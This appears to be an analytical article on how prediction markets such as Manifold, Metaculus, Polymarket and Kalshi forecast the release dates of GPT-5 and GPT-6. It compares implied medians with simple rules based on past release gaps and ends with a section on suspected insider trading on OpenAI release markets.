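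Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. One way to check this is to collect every market priced at 60% and see whether about 60% of them resolved YES. That test needs many unrelated events, and the release of GPT-5 adds roughly one.

Traders kept making new forecasts during the wait, so the record provides a little more evidence than a single observation. Three of their forecasts cover separate periods that make up most of the wait. In December 2023, traders gave a 38% chance of no launch before 2025. In mid-December 2024, they gave an 85% chance of no launch before March, and in April 2025, traders in RemNi's market gave a 54% chance of no launch before August. If all those odds were right, GPT-5 would have launched in August 2025 or later about 17% of the time (0.38 × 0.85 × 0.54).

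A one-in-six result is mildly surprising. Traders may have been too optimistic, perhaps because they put too much faith in rumours about GPT-5's training, or the odds may have been reasonable and this particular model was late. If OpenAI meant Orion to be GPT-5, traders could hardly have known in 2023 that it would disappoint. The early forecasts all erred in the same direction, but this is only weak evidence that traders were too optimistic, because a late model makes every early forecast look that way.

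### How far off the implied medians were

Implied medians show how large the errors were. At ManifoldAI's September 2024 prices, 43% for the February deadline and 62% for the March one, the median falls 7/19 of the way through February:

(50 − 43) / (62 − 43) × 28 days = 10.3 days, or 11 February 2025.

That was about six months too early, but only 16 days before OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. The traders may therefore have predicted the timing of OpenAI's next big model quite well but been wrong about which model would be called GPT-5.

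The table applies the same method to the other deadline series, alongside the medians from H559's Metaculus question on the announcement.

| Forecast | Made on | Median | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | December 2023 | September 2024 | about 9 months | about 20 months |
| ManifoldAI | 20 September 2024 | 11 February 2025 | 144 days | 321 days |
| Metaculus | 22 December 2024 | 5 July 2025 | 195 days | 228 days |
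| LCBOB | 11 April 2025 | 22 June 2025 | 72 days | 118 days |
| RemNi | 13 April 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 115 days | 116 days |
| Probably ManifoldAI | 17 April 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 105 days | 112 days |
| ManifoldAI | 12 July 2025 | 16 August 2025 | 35 days | 26 days |

The wait for GPT-5 was more than twice as long as expected in the first two forecasts. By April 2025, almost four months before the release, two of the three Manifold markets were within a week of the actual date.

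RemNi's median was off by only one day, but this was partly luck. At the same prices, the middle half of the probability ran from 22 June to 11 September, a range of nearly twelve weeks, and the chance of an August release was only 24%.

LCBOB's exact-month market is the outlier. Its unadjusted prices give a median release date of 20 June. Removing the five months that had already ended moves the median to 22 June. Cutting May from 29% to 19%, the same as June, to allow for the Ṁ300 order moves it to 30 June, still more than five weeks earlier than RemNi's. So the order and the months that had ended explain only a small part of the disagreement. A few people with different hunches could account for the rest, since one market had 38 traders and RemNi's market for January 2026 had 33.

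### What past gaps suggested

A forecaster in December 2023 could also have ignored the news and looked at the gaps between OpenAI's earlier releases. GPT-2 came out 8.2 months after GPT-1, GPT-3 came out 15.4 months after that, and GPT-4 another 33.6 months later. GPT-5 would have come out at the end of 2025 if the last gap had repeated, or around the beginning of 2029 if the gaps had kept doubling.

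GPT-5 came out 28.8 months after GPT-4, so assuming the same gap as between GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave a date just under five months late. Metaculus's median at the time was about eleven months early. The simple rule was also slightly more accurate than ManifoldAI's series nine months later, when forecasters had much more news to draw on.

But nobody in 2023 could have known that this was the right rule. The average of the three earlier gaps is 19 months, which would have put GPT-5 in mid-October 2024, close to what Metaculus forecasters expected. Depending on the rule, the same three gaps could support any date from 2024 to 2029. Traders also had reasons to expect a shorter gap, since OpenAI had much more money than before and faced serious competition from Google and others. They were right that OpenAI would speed up, but they overestimated how much.

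### Other forecasting sites

Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet dollars on events, opened a GPT-5 market in December 2023. Its odds were roughly in line with Manifold's and Metaculus's, so real money did not make people more cautious at first.

Polymarket had far more betting than Manifold. Its market on a release by 31 July 2025 had 2,508 traders and $2 million of volume, according to Struct, while manipool's Manifold market with nearly the same deadline had 85 traders. YES last traded on Polymarket at a tenth of a cent. Prices this late don't help compare forecasters, because by then everyone can see the answer. The same is largely true of the 99.9% in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) and the final 2.27% on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a 2023 release, which 176 people had answered by the time it closed on 1 January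 2024.

A more informative price comes from the week of the launch, when Polymarket bettors gave GPT-5 a 75% chance of coming out by Sunday 10 August. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (2025) reports that figure and attributes it to a podcast appearance by Altman, his posts on X and press leaks. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.06.

Metaculus forecasters' final predictions were close to the actual date. The final median on H559's question about the announcement was 14 August, a week late, with the middle half of the probability between 30 July and 12 September. On lbiii's question about public access, the median was 12 August. The first question had 1,229 forecasters, but its median was no more accurate than that of the second, which had 113.

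The two medians are also in the wrong order. OpenAI could not have made GPT-5 publicly available without announcing it, so the announcement should have had the earlier date. Someone could have made money from this contradiction on a trading site but not on Metaculus, where some forecasters had probably stopped updating their answers. H559's question still had a quarter of its probability on dates up to 30 July, a week before the launch.

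The Metaculus community's forecasts over the whole life of the question were much less impressive than its final median. On the site's baseline score, which is averaged over time, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly across the permitted dates gets zero. The community scored 7.0 on H559's question, which is only slightly better than an even spread, and 11.6 on lbiii's, which opened a year later.

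### GPT-4 and GPT-6

Manifold's forecasts for GPT-4 followed a similar course. In late 2022 traders were optimistic about a quick release, but they became less so in early 2023. The price jumped in February, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine and people speculated that it was GPT-4. The chatbot did use GPT-4, but a separate market on that question hovered between 50% and 60%. Traders were still very unsure about a release before March, and the clearest signal, the remark from Microsoft Germany, came only in the last week.

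OpenAI released GPT-6 earlier than people expected, although a forecaster might have concluded from GPT-4 and GPT-5 that its models come out later than expected. GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September 2026, less than 13 months after GPT-5.

A small group on Metaculus had expected GPT-6 much later. In October 2025, the median answer to *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) was 9 March 2027, with 16 forecasters. The listings beside H559's question show medians of 6 May 2027 in September, with 15 forecasters, and 27 May 2027 in November, with 17. With so few people, one new forecast or a couple of revisions could move the median by months. The launch came before the middle range of each forecast, and the earliest of these ranges began on 26 September 2026. If the ranges were well judged, this would happen about a quarter of the time.

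The table compares Metaculus with the two simplest rules based on past gaps.

| Method | GPT-5 forecast | Error | GPT-6 forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier gaps | mid-October 2024 | 10 months early | late May 2027 | 9 months late |
| Same gap as last time | end of December 2025 | 5 months late | start of January 2028 | 16 months late |
| Metaculus median, December 2023 and November 2025 | September 2024 | 11 months early | 27 May 2027 | 9 months late |

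Both times, the Metaculus median was close to the average gap between past releases. This may be a coincidence, but people reasoning from those releases would have made about the same forecast. The rule that was most accurate for GPT-5 was the least accurate for GPT-6.

Manifold traders were right to doubt an early GPT-6, at least over a short period. In the market *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6"*, they put the chance of a release before 1 June 2026 at 14% on 7 March and 9% on 9 May, when the market had 81 traders. The deadline passed without a launch, giving these forecasts Brier scores of 0.02 and 0.01. One commenter called GPT-6 "a 2027 story". Another argued that OpenAI was still in the middle of its 5.x models and would not jump to 6 so soon.

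The only Manifold price for later dates comes from *Will OpenAI release a product named ChatGPT6?* (2025), a market with 11 traders. In May 2026, it stood at 86% for a release by the end of 2027. Spreading the difference between that price and the other market's 9% evenly over the months in between gives a median release date in April 2027, about the same as on Metaculus. This estimate is very rough, because the two markets had different naming rules and traders might not have spread the probability evenly.

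The name was a bigger problem for forecasters with GPT-6 than with GPT-5. In August 2026, OpenAI talked about a coming model called Astra without saying whether it would be GPT-6. On 25 August, nine days before the launch, Polymarket's probability of a GPT-6 release by 30 September fell 13.5 points in a day to 43%, according to Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*.

Kalshi had separate deadline series for the release of Astra under any name and for the release of a model called GPT-6 or greater. The day before the launch, a release before October stood at about 98.5% in the first and 88% in the second. As Hari (2026), in *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, points out, dividing one by the other gives the market's estimate of the chance that Astra would be called GPT-6 if it came out:

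P(called GPT-6, given a release) = 88% / 98.5% = 89%.

That price had been very unstable. At 11 that morning, the best offer to buy YES on GPT-6 before October was 19 cents. By 12:30 the price was above 80 cents, while the Astra series had barely moved. Hari found no statement from OpenAI that could explain the reversal, and thought traders were mostly reacting to one another. Hari also gave six AI models the public evidence without the prices, and their median estimate for the name was 39%. The market turned out to be right, but its price ninety minutes earlier had implied the opposite forecast.

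GPT-6's rollout also raised a question that GPT-5's had not, about which stage of access counts as a release. On 3 September OpenAI gave access only to selected organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Business customers and Pro subscribers, on plans costing $100 or $200 a month, began to get it a day later (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Many other subscribers were still waiting, and Altman apologised for the rollout (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*).

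Under RemNi's main condition, that any consumer willing to pay could get access, the release date would have been 4 September at the earliest. It would have been later under ManifoldAI's example of a reasonable price, the Plus plan. Polymarket traders put the probability of Astra's release by 3 September at 85.5% the day before, but the market's resolution could have depended largely on whether selected organisations counted as the public.

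### Trading on inside information

A sudden change in a market's odds without public news can be a sign that someone is trading on inside information. There is no evidence of this for Kalshi's GPT-6 reversal, but people at OpenAI have had the knowledge and the opportunity to bet on release dates.

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket. A company spokesperson confirmed that its rules forbid this, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI has not disclosed who the employee was or what they bet on, so the case can't be tied to GPT-5.

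The evidence about GPT-5 itself is weaker. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, including some on GPT-5's release date. The company looked at signs such as an account's age, trading history and bet sizes, which can reveal a suspicious pattern but can't prove what a trader knew. In its most striking example, 13 accounts with no previous trades bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. During GPT-5's launch week, Digital Money Box mentioned speculation that large purchases by new accounts came from insiders.

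Insiders can make a market more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, defending the incentive the platform gives people to "divulge information to the market". Inside information would help most in the last days before a launch, when the company has settled on a date, and much less a year ahead, when employees may know the plan but not whether the company will keep to it. Before GPT-4 launched, a Manifold trader who claimed to have inside information bet everything on a release by a certain date and reportedly lost when OpenAI delayed the launch.
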